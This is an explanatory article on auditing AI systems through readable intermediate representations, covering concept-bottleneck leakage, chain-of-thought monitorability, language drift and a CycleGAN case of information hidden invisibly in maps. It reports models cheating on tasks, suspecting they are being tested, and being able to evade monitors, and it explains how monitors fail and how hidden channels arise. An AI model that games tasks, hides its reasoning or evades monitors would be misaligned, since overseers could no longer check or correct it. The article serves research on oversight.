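# Auditing AI systems through readable intermediate representations, and what training for performance does to them

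## What is an interpretable intermediate representation?

An intermediate representation is anything an AI system produces from its input and then uses to compute its output. In most current systems, it consists of long lists of numbers that nobody can read directly. An interpretable intermediate representation has a form that a person can follow, such as a short list of named concepts with a value for each, or a passage of written reasoning. Engineers build systems that produce these representations, or look for them inside existing systems, so that someone can inspect how a system reached its output as well as the output itself. Researchers call the inspector a monitor. It may be a regulator, a physician who relies on diagnostic software, a safety team at an AI company, or another AI model that reads the system's reasoning and flags problems.

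Suppose a bank uses software that reads a loan application file and outputs either "approve" or "refuse". An auditor with access only to the inputs and outputs can check thousands of decisions to see whether applicants from one district fare worse than similar applicants from another. She can also alter a file and run it again to see whether the decision changes. Now suppose the software first turns each file into four values (debt relative to income, stability of employment, repayment record and collateral) and bases its decision only on those. For one refused applicant, the values are moderate debt, unstable employment, good repayment and adequate collateral, but the file shows nine years with the same employer. The software has misread the file, and the auditor can correct that value and rerun the last step to see whether the refusal stands. Another applicant may have been refused with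 four accurate values because he owes too much. Both applicants received the same output, so the auditor needs the intermediate values to tell whether a refusal came from an error or from the bank's lending policy.

The difference matters legally to lenders in the United States. In *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022), the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, concluded that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires creditors to give applicants specific reasons for refusing them credit, even when the creditors' algorithms are too complex for them to identify those reasons.

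The auditor's check works only if the value labelled "employment" tracks employment and the decision depends on that value. Whether either condition holds depends on how the system acquired its intermediate representation, which for most AI systems means how it was trained.

### Networks and their activations

A neural network is a mathematical function made of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using adjustable settings called weights, applies a simple fixed operation, and passes the resulting list to the next layer. The lists produced inside the network as it processes an input are its activations. Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a formula that gives a high number for bad outputs and a low number for good ones. A program calculates how the loss would change with each weight, shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats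 this over many examples. When developers can judge an output but cannot supply the correct one in advance, they often use reinforcement learning (RL). The system makes an attempt, a scoring rule gives it a reward, and training makes highly rewarded attempts more likely.

### Named concepts, written reasoning and described activations

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, arranged an image classifier much like the loan software above. A radiologist using a model to grade knee osteoarthritis might ask whether the model judged the joint space too narrow, or what it would predict if she told it that the x-ray showed a bone spur. An ordinary network maps pixels directly to a grade, so she has no way to ask it either question. Koh and colleagues resized one layer to have one unit for each of ten clinical variables, or concepts, and added a loss term for the gap between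 each unit's value and the radiologists' own assessment. If g maps an x-ray x to concept values and f maps concept values to a grade, the prediction is f(g(x)). The concepts are called a "bottleneck" because the grade depends on the image only through them.

A chain of thought (CoT) is the text a language model writes before it answers or acts. The model produces one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next, so a model that writes out a calculation can use its earlier lines. People first got models to write a CoT by asking for one in the prompt, and found that this improved answers to hard problems. Developers later trained "reasoning models" to reason at length before answering.

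Activations can also be translated into text. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), from the AI company Anthropic, describes a pair of models built for this. One turns a language model's activations into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activations from the description alone. When the language model Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", the descriptions pointed to "rabbit" as the planned rhyme before the model had written the second line. In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, the descriptions showed signs 16% of the time that Claude suspected it was being tested. Claude never wrote this, so an auditor who read only its answers and chain of thought would have missed it. But Anthropic also reports that the descriptions sometimes contain invented details. The model under study computes with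 its activations and never uses the descriptions, which are another model's translations and may be inaccurate.

### Properties that come apart

Researchers distinguish several ways a readable text can fail an auditor. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) defines legibility as whether a person can follow the reasoning, and coverage as whether the text contains all the reasoning that person would need to reach the same output. The paper illustrates the difference with a problem, posed in English, about finding the hypotenuse of a right triangle with legs of 3 and 4. A complete derivation in German scores 4 out of 4 for coverage but 0 out of 4 for legibility, because the paper assumes a reader who knows the language of the question and has no translator. The line "I must compute sqrt(25) = 5" scores 4 out of 4 for legibility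 but 2 out of 4 for coverage, because it doesn't show where the 25 came from.

A representation is faithful if it reflects what actually determined the output. A text can be legible and contain an argument sufficient for the conclusion, yet still be unfaithful. For example, the loan software might produce a paragraph about the applicant's debts when her postcode had determined the decision. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, contrast faithfulness with plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. They worry about a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's reasoning, in which case a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind to give her.

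Human readers cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful by reading it more carefully. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that if readers understood the model well enough to judge this, they would not need the explanation. Showing that people work better with explanations does not establish faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the content-word highlights and would make better decisions, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the system reached its answers. Researchers therefore use indirect tests, but these rest on different assumptions and can give different results across tasks and models, according to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on such tests. Jacovi and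 Goldberg would replace the yes-or-no question with whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given use, on a given kind of input. That seems right for auditing, where the stakes vary so much from case to case.

Text is load-bearing when the model needs it to reach its output. Content can be legible and accurate without being load-bearing. Koh and colleagues mention networks that predict concepts as a side task, with one branch running from the image to the concepts and another from the image to the answer. An auditor could find every concept value correct, change one, and see no effect on the answer, because the answer never depended on them. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes the reverse case, in which a chain of thought acts as scaffolding. The model needs the extra computation that comes with writing the tokens, but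 the words do not reflect that computation, and in the extreme case they could be a row of dots. Removing such text would harm the answer even though reading it would explain nothing, so testing whether a model needs its chain of thought cannot by itself establish that the chain is faithful.

Monitorability is how well a monitor can identify a given property of a model's behaviour, here from the chain of thought, so it depends on the monitor as well as on the text. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) had a jury of three language models judge another model's security analyses of pieces of code. The jurors saw the code, the reasoning, the final answer and a reference answer. They matched the human verdict (correct, partially correct or incorrect) 42% of the time, whereas labelling every analysis "correct"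 would have matched it 53% of the time. In one case, all three accepted a claim about a memory overflow that any careful reader of the code could have refuted. Two human experts with the same material agreed with each other moderately well, which suggests that the material was usable and the jury was weak. The sample was only 59 analyses, but it is enough to show that a monitor's failure need not mean that the reasoning was unfaithful.

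Li and colleagues caution that auditors may be reading a summary of the chain of thought, because some providers release one instead of the original. A summary may leave out hesitations and reversals that would be useful to a monitor.

### What the training score leaves open

In the loan example, a person chose the four labels, and something in the training had to attach them to the right quantities. Ordinary training doesn't do this. Its loss is usually a sum of terms L(f(g(x)), y), each comparing a prediction with the correct answer y, so the middle values g(x) affect the loss only through the prediction. Suppose a network keeps debt in one unit and employment in another. Swapping the two units, along with the connections that read them, changes neither the predictions nor the loss. Replacing the two values with their sum and difference also leaves the loss unchanged if the next layer undoes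 the mixing, so minimising the loss does not favour the version a person could read.

Koh and colleagues add a term to the loss that removes much of this freedom. A factor λ sets how much weight the concepts get relative to the prediction, and as λ approaches zero the system becomes an ordinary network again. Even with this term, a concept's value can carry information about the task beyond what the concept means, which is called leakage.

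Written reasoning has the same freedom when developers train with an outcome reward, one that depends only on the final output. If a model came to write "refuse" in its notes wherever an English speaker would write "approve", and used its notes accordingly, its rewards would not change. The words keep their ordinary meanings mostly because the model learned from human text before RL began. The same issue arises with text decoded from activations. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train a pair of models to minimise the squared distance between the original activations and the rebuilt ones. They state that this objective does not require the description in between to be readable, or even related in meaning to the activations. A private code shared by both models would work as well. To keep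 the descriptions in English, they first train the models on ordinary summaries and then penalise drift from that starting point.

Outcome scoring also doesn't measure how much of the work passes through the readable part. A language model runs all its layers for each token it writes, so the decisive step can take place in the activations rather than in the text. A correct answer receives the full reward in both cases.

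### The 2025 case for reading the chain of thought

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, July 2025) explains why someone might rely on a chain of thought despite all this. Researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and several other organisations wrote the paper, which remains the standard statement of the argument.

In a transformer, the network design behind nearly all leading language models, information moves up through a fixed stack of layers. It can also move sideways, from earlier tokens to later ones, but never from a higher layer to a lower one. A result from the top of the stack can re-enter at the bottom only if the model writes it as a token and takes that token in as new input. As a simplified example, if each layer performs one step, a model with 100 layers cannot solve a problem that takes 1,000 steps, each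 dependent on the one before, in a single pass. It has to write down intermediate results and continue from them, using the text as working memory.

This shows that information must pass through the text, but not that people can understand it. Korbak and colleagues expect it to be readable because models learn from so much human writing that they tend to use words in their chains of thought roughly as people do. They call the combination the externalized reasoning property: for sufficiently difficult tasks, transformers must use the chain of thought as working memory, and by default humans can understand it. This matters for safety because the most serious harms, such as a model sabotaging its developer's work or copying itself elsewhere unnoticed, probably require planning and evasion, and therefore long reasoning. Of these three premises, the one about architecture is the firmest, since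 readability is only an observed tendency and Korbak and colleagues leave open whether the most serious harms require difficult reasoning.

Korbak and colleagues also observe that models often think out loud when they don't need to. Models that cheated on tasks or fell for planted instructions have written things like "Let's hack" in their reasoning. They do not know how much of the success of monitoring so far comes from this tendency and how much from models needing to reason in text. The difference matters because further training could remove the tendency where the text isn't needed. In a later talk, Korbak (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, argued that researchers had overstated the case for unfaithfulness by testing models on questions too easy to require a chain of thought, where the written reasoning can be unfaithful without making the answer worse. This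 is a good argument against dismissing the method in general, but it doesn't address harmful acts that are also easy enough to do without a chain of thought.

Korbak and colleagues write that developers do not score the chain of thought directly during outcome-based RL, so it changes only insofar as it helps produce a rewarded answer. The model therefore faces little pressure to make its reasoning look acceptable, and the reasoning may reveal an intention that training has taught the model to keep out of its answers. But because developers do not score the reasoning, the model also gets no reward for keeping it in plain language.

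This is one of several reasons Korbak and colleagues called the opportunity fragile. With more outcome-based RL, chains of thought might drift away from legible English. Developers might reward or penalise the text itself to make it shorter or more presentable, and so weaken its connection to what the model does. Training the answer to please human raters may also change the reasoning, because the same weights produce both. New architectures might do long reasoning in activations, without text (latent reasoning). Korbak and colleagues therefore recommended monitoring as an addition to other safety methods. They also warned that when a task does not require written reasoning, a harmless-looking chain of thought is not strong evidence that the model is safe.

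Developers' own reports have since supported the warning. As Davies and Bearman recount, OpenAI disclosed in September 2026 that its GPT-6 Astra model "shows a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models", and that it can complete a much larger set of tasks without a chain of thought. OpenAI also reports that Astra-class models could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions, though this finding is based largely on tests in which the models were instructed to do so. It says it has seen no evidence of reasoning concealed within ordinary-looking text.

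## What happens when a network must decide through named concepts or words?

Concept bottlenecks are the easiest readable representations to check, because people choose the concepts in advance and label every training example with the correct value of each. Researchers can then compare what a unit is supposed to mean with the information it carries, which is much harder with a chain of thought. Most of the basic experiments date from 2017 to 2022 and used networks that are tiny by current standards, but they still show how a readable layer can lose its meaning while the system's answers improve.

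### Training a concept bottleneck

In the design of Koh and colleagues, the concept predictor g feeds the label predictor f, and one loss combines the errors of both, where y is the correct output and c the annotators' concept values:

output error of f(g(x)) against y + λ × (sum of the errors of each concept value in g(x) against c)

The designer picks λ, the weight on concept accuracy. Joint training minimises the whole loss at once, so g can change its concept values to help f. Sequential training first fits g to the annotators' concept values, then freezes it and fits f to the values that g produces. Independent training fits g in the same way but fits f to the annotators' values, so f first receives g's output when the finished system runs.

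Koh and colleagues tried all three on two tasks. One was the knee grading, with ten clinical variables as the concepts and 36,369 x-rays graded from 0 to 3. The other used 11,788 photographs of birds from 200 species, with 112 yes-or-no attributes, such as wing colour, as the concepts. For comparison, they trained a standard network on the outputs alone. The knee column below gives the root mean square error (RMSE), which is roughly the typical error in grades.

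| Training | Knee grade (RMSE) | Bird species (share wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Standard network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

The bottleneck did not increase error on the knee task, where radiologists use the same ten variables to assign the grade. On the bird task, joint training misidentified 2.4 percentage points more photographs than the standard network did, and the other two methods misidentified over 6 points more. A network that predicted the bird attributes as a side task, with no bottleneck, got only 16.2% wrong, so the extra errors came from having to decide through the attributes, not from learning them. The bird task also favoured the bottleneck, because Koh and colleagues used a majority vote to give every bird of a species the same attributes.

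Somebody also has to annotate the concepts, though needing less training data can offset part of that work. On the knee task, a sequential bottleneck trained on about a quarter of the data performed about as well as the standard network trained on all of it. Concepts also helped when the birds' backgrounds changed. Koh and colleagues trained the networks on images that paired each bird species with its own type of background, then shuffled the backgrounds for the test. The standard network misidentified 62.7% of the birds, compared with 48.2% for the joint bottleneck.

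To measure how much a person could gain by correcting concepts, Koh and colleagues simulated an expert by replacing predicted values with the annotators' values. Correcting two of the ten knee variables cut the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. With all ten corrected, the independently trained model did best, as expected, since its label predictor had been trained on the annotators' values. But in a joint model with λ set to 0.01, supplying the correct concept values made the knee grades slightly worse. Correct values should have helped if the label predictor used the concepts as labelled.

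### How a score can carry more than its label

The explanation is leakage. Suppose a classifier has to separate two bird species, A and B, in photographs taken in poor light. In each species, 65% of the birds have brown wings, but the light is too poor to tell which ones. The best estimate for "brown wings" is then 0.65 for every photograph, which carries no information about the species. But the photographs also show the beak, which differs between the species. Joint training can push the concept predictor to encode this difference in the wing score, outputting 0.61 when the beak belongs to A and 0.69 when it belongs to B.

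A person would read both scores as "probably brown wings". The label predictor can subtract 0.65 from each score and multiply by 100, which gives −4 for A and 4 for B. The sigmoid function, which turns these numbers into probabilities, then gives the correct species a probability of 98% in both cases.

Spreading the scores lowers the total training loss. A classifier's error is usually the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct answer. Moving the scores to 0.61 and 0.69 raises the average concept error from 0.647 to 0.651, but it lowers the output error from 0.693, the value for a coin flip, to 0.018. The concept term would need a weight λ of more than about 190 for this change to increase the total loss. Koh and colleagues used 1 for the knees and 0.01 for the birds, choosing the values that gave the best task accuracy while keeping concept accuracy high.

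Suppose an ornithologist examines a bird of species A, sees that its wings are brown, and corrects the score to 1. The label predictor subtracts 0.65, multiplies by 100 to get 35, and returns species B with near certainty, so an accurate correction produces the wrong label. An auditor who checked only concept accuracy would have found nothing wrong, because the concept score looked reasonable and its average accuracy barely changed.

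### The experiments that exposed leakage

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, tested for leakage by shrinking the knee bottleneck to a single concept. If the model used that concept only for what it meant, it should have done no better than a model given the radiologists' value for it. The model given the radiologists' value had an error between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the concept. The joint bottleneck had an error between 0.44 and 0.50, almost as low as with all ten concepts (0.42), so one unit labelled with one clinical variable was carrying most of what the network could extract about the grade.

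Sequential and independent training came much closer to the radiologists' values, and Margeloiu and colleagues concluded that independent training might be the only version that worked as promised. It is surprising that sequential training might fall short, since its concept predictor never receives any information about the final task.

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that concept scores can carry information beyond the concepts they are named for. They removed every 4 and 5 from a set of handwritten digits, then trained a concept predictor on two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", so the correct value of both was always "no". They froze this predictor and trained a second network to tell odd digits from even ones using only the two scores. The second network was right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

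The concept predictor's training did not reward it for encoding whether a digit was odd. But a concept score depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between "4" and "not 4", so some digits score higher than others even when none is a 4. The scores therefore retain some information about how the images are arranged relative to one another, and the second network can use it. This kind of leakage can occur even when the two networks are not trained together.

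Concept scores can carry information beyond the concepts they name, and the amount depends on engineering details unrelated to the concepts. In an artificial task, the true concept values supported 74.5% accuracy, while a sequential bottleneck reached 95.9%. When Mahinpei and colleagues squeezed the same concept scores into the range from 0 to 1, accuracy fell to 89.5%. An auditor who finds that a tremor score strongly predicts Parkinson's disease therefore cannot conclude that tremor and the disease are correlated in the data, because the score may be predictive for other reasons.

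The problem gets worse when the named concepts leave out something the task needs. Mahinpei and colleagues built a task with three independent yes-or-no concepts, where the answer was whichever value at least two of them shared. The best possible accuracy from only two concepts is 75%, because the answer is certain when the two agree and a guess when they differ. A joint bottleneck with units for only two concepts scored above 90%, because both units also carried information about the third.

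Mahinpei and colleagues added an unlabelled unit to represent the missing concept. It did not reliably do so, and in some runs it encoded information about the two named concepts instead. Removing the correlations between units also failed, because two uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other.

Concept predictions can also depend on the wrong parts of the input. Margeloiu and colleagues used saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most affect a value, and found that "wing pattern" depended on the whole bird and "leg colour" did not depend on the leg. This was true of the independently trained model too. They allowed that the saliency methods might be at fault, but *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities* reached a similar conclusion after finding that many concept models in practical use changed their predictions when parts of the input that should not matter to a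 concept were altered. In the bird data, one reason may be that if all members of a species share the same recorded leg colour, a network can get the colour right by recognising the species from its head.

### Remedies and what they cost

The most direct remedy is to round each concept prediction. A hard concept bottleneck passes only "yes" or "no" to the label predictor, so 0.61 and 0.69 both become "yes" and the code disappears. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, tested this on the bird photographs and on hospital records from 17,289 patients, using concepts such as "severe fever" to predict a warning score. They counted a concept prediction as correct only if every concept was right, which is a strict test with 112 bird attributes.

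On the bird photographs, the joint soft model with λ = 0.01 identified the right species 82.1% of the time but got all the attributes right only 0.1% of the time. The hard model had a lower species accuracy, 79.5%, but got all the attributes right for 68.0% of the photographs. When Havasi and colleagues supplied correct concept values, the hard models improved steadily, while the joint soft models got worse, even when every concept was supplied.

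Havasi and colleagues traced the lost accuracy to two causes. First, an ordinary concept predictor scores each concept separately, so its scores cannot reflect that an animal with fur is unlikely to have scales. They replaced it with an autoregressive predictor, which predicts concepts one at a time, taking the earlier ones into account. This raised species accuracy to 81.7% and the share of photographs with every attribute predicted correctly to 81.4%.

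The second cause is that the concept list may be incomplete. To address this, they added a side channel, a set of unnamed yes-or-no units that learn whatever else the label predictor needs. When only some of the concepts were available, the side channel restored the accuracy that the soft model had gained through leakage.

The full version needed much more computation than a soft bottleneck. By the paper's approximate timings, it took 4.9 hours to train on the birds, compared with 53 minutes for the soft bottleneck, and 2.6 hours on the hospital records, compared with 8 minutes. Each prediction also required averaging over 200 sampled sets of concepts.

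A side channel also leaves part of the decision unexplained. Havasi and colleagues proposed a completeness score to say how large that part is:

C = I(y; c) / I(y; c, x)

Here I(y; c) is the mutual information between the output and the concepts, or how much knowing the concepts reduces uncertainty about the output. The denominator is the reduction from knowing both the concepts and the input. A score of 1 means the concepts contain everything relevant in the input, and a score of 0 means they contain nothing relevant. The designer can also average out the side channel so that the system decides from the named concepts alone.

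Koh and colleagues had warned that a side channel would make corrections less effective, because it might carry its own version of the concept a person had changed. Havasi and colleagues found that corrections still worked almost as well as in a model trained on the full list. That is reassuring for a doctor who wants better predictions, but less so for a lender's auditor, because accuracy after corrections doesn't show whether the unnamed units contain the applicant's postcode.

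Rounding has limits too. Mahinpei and colleagues made 100 meaningless yes-or-no concepts by randomly dividing the space of digit images. The exact labels for these concepts predicted whether a digit was odd or even with 78% accuracy, and the scores did so with 92%. A long enough list of hard concepts can therefore describe the input in detail, whatever the concepts mean. Strictly, the 78% isn't leakage, since the random labels themselves are related to the digits.

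### Measuring leakage since 2025

More recent work has concentrated on measuring leakage. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) explains that ordinary testing can miss leakage because it does not directly affect a model's performance. In one of the paper's examples, a model improves its prediction of "male" by encoding the name of a basketball team in the concept "young". The paper's score adds concepts one at a time, from least to most related to the label, and measures at each step how much better the learned values predict the label than the true values do. The score is zero when the learned values never give an advantage.

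Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, proposed two measures of leakage based on mutual information. Concepts-task leakage is how much more information a predicted concept gives about the label than its true value does. Interconcept leakage is how much more information two predicted concepts give about each other than their true values do. In the invented bird case, the true wing colour gives no information about the species and the predicted score identifies it completely, so concepts-task leakage is at its maximum of one bit.

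*Measuring What Matters* (2026) applied both scores to four designs, each trained once. Concepts-task leakage was 0.052 for the ordinary concept bottleneck and 0.098 for a concept embedding model, which represents each concept by a list of numbers instead of one. A probabilistic design had the most leakage, at 0.108. The embedding model's result fits the argument in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) that richer concept representations tend to amplify leakage.

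The fourth design, an energy-based bottleneck, had a leakage score of only 0.002 because it predicts the label from the image rather than from its concepts. A low leakage score is therefore reassuring only if the auditor has also shown that the output depends on the concepts.

Estimates of leakage are somewhat fragile. In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) found that their information-based measure detected leakage trends in artificial data, but that its stability depended on which classifier they used to compute it. They mostly left tests on real data sets to later work.

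Some researchers now doubt that leakage is always worth removing. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026), a position paper, counts a side channel as a route for leakage and notes that forcing the label predictor to use only the bottleneck can greatly reduce accuracy. It adds that the evidence that leakage makes models harder to interpret is often inconclusive, and that banning it would produce impractical models wherever the concept list is incomplete. The point about accuracy is strong, because real concept lists usually are incomplete. For an audit, though, it matters where the extra information goes. If it sits in unnamed units, the auditor at least knows which part of the decision she cannot read, but if it sits in the second decimal place of the score for "brown wings", she will misread a part that looks clear.

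### Concept layers in language models

No fixed set of concepts covers everything people write about, so any list used in a language model will be incomplete. *From Found to Designed* (2026) observes that researchers have only recently begun to build concepts into the core structure of these models. The survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) reports the familiar trade-off that the bottleneck discards information its concepts do not capture. To keep that information, some designs add a pathway with no named concepts. They use adversarial training to remove concept information from this pathway so that it does not duplicate the named concepts, which was Koh and colleagues' concern about side channels.

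One approach is to add concepts to an existing model. *Concept Layers* (2025) describes how to project a language model's activations onto named concepts at any chosen layer, so that a person can inspect or change them. In *Gated Concept Adapters*, Ranjbar, Momtazi and Homayounpoor (2026) attach small modules to several layers of existing models. Each module reduces the activations to a few values, and the final prediction uses only those values. Training uses no concept labels. Afterwards, the researchers look for the phrases that most activate each value and have a language model propose a name. They treat the name as a summary of the evidence, not as the value's true meaning.

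To test whether the values matter, researchers delete the ones that most support a prediction and compare the effect with deleting the same number at random. A much larger effect shows that the prediction depends on the chosen values, though it doesn't show that their names are right. The loss in performance varied by task. The system detected toxic comments almost as well as an unconstrained model. It did worse at classifying emotions, especially rare ones, although training the underlying model on the task first and then freezing it closed much of the gap. The version without concepts was clearly better at filling in missing verbs, a task that required ranking the model's whole vocabulary. Information passing from one layer to the next bypasses the concepts, so only the last step of the decision goes through them.

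Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, went further and built concepts into a model from the start of training. Their model, Steerling-8B, comes from the company Guide Labs and has about 8 billion parameters. To get concept labels at that scale, they extracted hundreds of millions of tags from documents, merged them into over 33,000 concepts, and trained an annotator that labelled more than a trillion tokens of text.

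The concept layer sits just before the model chooses its words. It splits each candidate word's score into an exact sum of contributions, so a person can see how much each concept added and can strengthen or weaken it. The model also has room for information that the named concepts lack, as in Havasi and colleagues' design.

Madsen and colleagues trained models with and without the concept layer over a thousandfold range of computing power. They report that the layer imposed a small penalty that stayed constant with scale, and that larger models predicted the concepts more accurately and relied on them for more of each prediction. The finished model came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of open models of similar size, which had used roughly 2 to 16 times as much computing power. That comparison is weak evidence about the layer's penalty, because the models differ in other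 ways. The matched runs with and without the layer are better evidence, and they count against the older worry that the penalty for readability must grow with model size.

However, the developer made these measurements using its own metrics. An exact sum shows how much the "legal language" unit contributed to a word, but the unit could still carry other information. The experiment with random labels is also relevant, since a list of 33,000 concepts can describe a passage in great detail even if not every concept means what its name suggests.

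### Replacing the concepts with words

Models that use written language can avoid relying on a fixed list of concepts. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes an image classifier that first writes a caption and then predicts the label from the caption alone. *Chat-CBM* (2025) uses an existing language model to predict the label from concept words instead of numerical scores. A user can correct a concept, add one that the designers left out, or offer advice in plain language. Both designs protect the meaning of the words by limiting what training can change. The caption system trains its two stages independently, and Chat-CBM keeps its language model frozen.

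Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017), in *Deal or No Deal?*, used a large collection of human negotiations to train networks to bargain in English. The networks bargained much better when trained to maximise their success in the negotiation than when trained to imitate human sentences. Lewis and colleagues listed making the language more varied "without diverging from human language" as a problem for later work. Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, cite this work as a case in which networks that had started with human language quickly moved away from it under a task reward, a change researchers call language drift.

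It is hard to measure how far the language has moved in a negotiation, because a negotiation has no correct wording. Lee and colleagues measured it in a translation task. One network translated a French sentence into English, and a second translated that English into German. Both had first learned ordinary translation. The first network then received a reward equal to the log-probability that the second network gave to the correct German sentence, while the second trained directly on the German. The reward included no measure of the English itself.

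Lee and colleagues scored both steps with BLEU, a measure from 0 to 100 of how closely a translation matches a human one. In the rows below that include a language model, the model was trained on Wikipedia text.

| Training | French to English | French to German via English |
|---|---|---|
| Before joint training | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| Second network only | 27.18 | 22.37 |
| Both, task reward only | 12.38 | 24.51 |
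| Both, with grounding | 14.20 | 26.23 |
| Both, with a language model | 21.63 | 26.88 |
| Both, with both | 23.65 | 27.87 |

Training on the task reward alone raised the German score by about 8 points but cut the English score by more than half. For a sentence about an old man in a black jacket looking at a table, the first network produced "a old teaching black watching on the table" and then repeated "table" several more times. The word "man" was missing, but the second network still produced the German for it. In one trained model, "punk" had come to mean "child". "Punk" appeared in 15 of the 35 test sentences whose human translation contained "child", although no training example linked the two words.

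Most of the German gain did not require any drift. Training only the second network, with the English left unchanged, gave 6 of the 8 points. Letting the English drift added the last 2 points but made it less readable. Training with the constraints in the lower rows gave a larger total gain without that loss.

A fixed language model was the stronger of the two constraints. Lee and colleagues added its weighted log-probability for the English sentence to the reward, so the first network lost reward for writing sentences to which the language model assigned low probability. This brought back grammar and function words such as "to", and raised the English score from 12.38 to 21.63.

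But a language model of this kind measures only whether a sentence is plausible English. Lee and colleagues point out that two networks could use "democracy is a political system" to mean "two elephants and one lion", and the language model would still rate the sentence as plausible. In practice, their constrained network overused common tokens, particularly quotation marks, and sometimes still swapped the meanings of words.

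Grounding links the words to something outside the two networks. Each sentence in the data described a photograph, so Lee and colleagues used a separate network trained to match captions with images, and rewarded the first network when its English matched the right photograph. This reward alone improved the English little. Combined with the language model, it gave the best German results, and Lee and colleagues found no swapped words like "punk". With a language model trained on image captions instead of Wikipedia, the combined method raised the English score to 26.24, close to its starting value.

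A related penalty compares the network with a frozen reference model. It reduces the reward in proportion to log p(text) − log q(text), where p is the probability under the network being trained and q the probability under the reference. The average penalty is zero if the two models write alike, so there is less incentive to overuse the most common phrases. Developers use this penalty to train language models, and the penalty that keeps natural language autoencoders writing English serves the same purpose. Comparing with a reference shares the weakness that a phrase can stay likely while the network changes how it uses it. Whether chains of thought drift under outcome rewards is a separate empirical question, since the same model writes and reads them and the text is far longer.

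### A message hidden in an ordinary-looking map

Drifted English looks strange, so a reader can tell that something has gone wrong, but Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, found a case where the intermediate representation looked normal. Steganography means hiding a message inside something innocuous. Chu and colleagues trained CycleGAN, a method for translating between two kinds of image, on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 street maps.

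One network, F, turned photographs into maps, and another, G, turned maps into photographs. Training rewarded them for producing images that other networks classified as real maps and photographs, and for minimising the difference between a photograph x and its reconstruction, G(F(x)). The designers hoped that this would force F to record the photograph's content in the visible features of the map.

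A street map leaves out details such as roof colours and the positions of trees, so many different photographs correspond to the same map. Yet the photographs reconstructed from the maps were nearly perfect. In one, a pattern of black dots on a white roof reappeared exactly, although that part of the map looked solid grey. When Chu and colleagues amplified the map's contrast, they found a faint, fine-grained pattern in the areas that had looked empty.

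Adding random noise to the map changed the reconstructed photograph almost as much as any noise could, even when the noise was about 3 brightness levels out of 256, too small to see. Compressing the map as a JPEG destroyed the reconstruction. Smoother disturbances, which affected the visible streets and blocks more, did much less damage. These tests confirmed that most of the information about the photograph was in the part of the map that people cannot see.

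Chu and colleagues also showed that they could make G produce a photograph of their choice by adding an invisible pattern to almost any map. The pattern they needed became fainter as training went on, which indicates that G was becoming more sensitive to small signals while F was learning to send them. The two halves of a joint concept bottleneck can adapt to each other in the same way.

Requiring the maps to look real did not prevent F from hiding details in them, and may have encouraged it, because visible marks would have made the maps less realistic. The same could in principle happen to text under a fluency reward, though a short sentence has far less room for hidden information than an image with thousands of pixels. Compression and noise remove differences too small for a person to notice, as rounding a concept score does. Chu and colleagues also suggested, but had not yet tested,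 adding a fourth channel to the image to hold the leftover details, so that F would have less need to hide them in the map. This would still be a side channel, and a person looking at the map could not read its contents.

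## How is the readability of a chain of thought measured?

Researchers measure the readability of a chain of thought indirectly, because nobody can write down the correct one for a model's answer. This differs from a "wing colour" unit, whose correct value annotators can decide. Researchers plant a hint in the question and check whether the reasoning mentions it, test how well a monitor can predict the model's behaviour from its reasoning, or have another language model grade the text.

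### Grading the text

Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind wrote a prompt that lets any capable language model grade a chain of thought for legibility and coverage. The grader reads a definition of each score, some worked examples such as the triangle problem, and a task with the chain of thought a model wrote for it. It gives 0 for legibility if the text is gibberish or in a different language from the question, 2 if some parts make sense and others don't, and 4 if an unaided person could follow everything. For coverage, 0 means none of the intermediate steps appear, 2 means several important ones are missing, and 4 means a reader could reach the answer without adding any reasoning.

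The measurement uses only chains of thought that lead to correct answers on hard problems, because an easy problem may not require a chain of thought, and a failed attempt may be muddled because the problem was too hard for the model. When a model solves a hard problem, it must have done the necessary reasoning, so steps missing from the chain of thought suggest that it carried them out in its activations.

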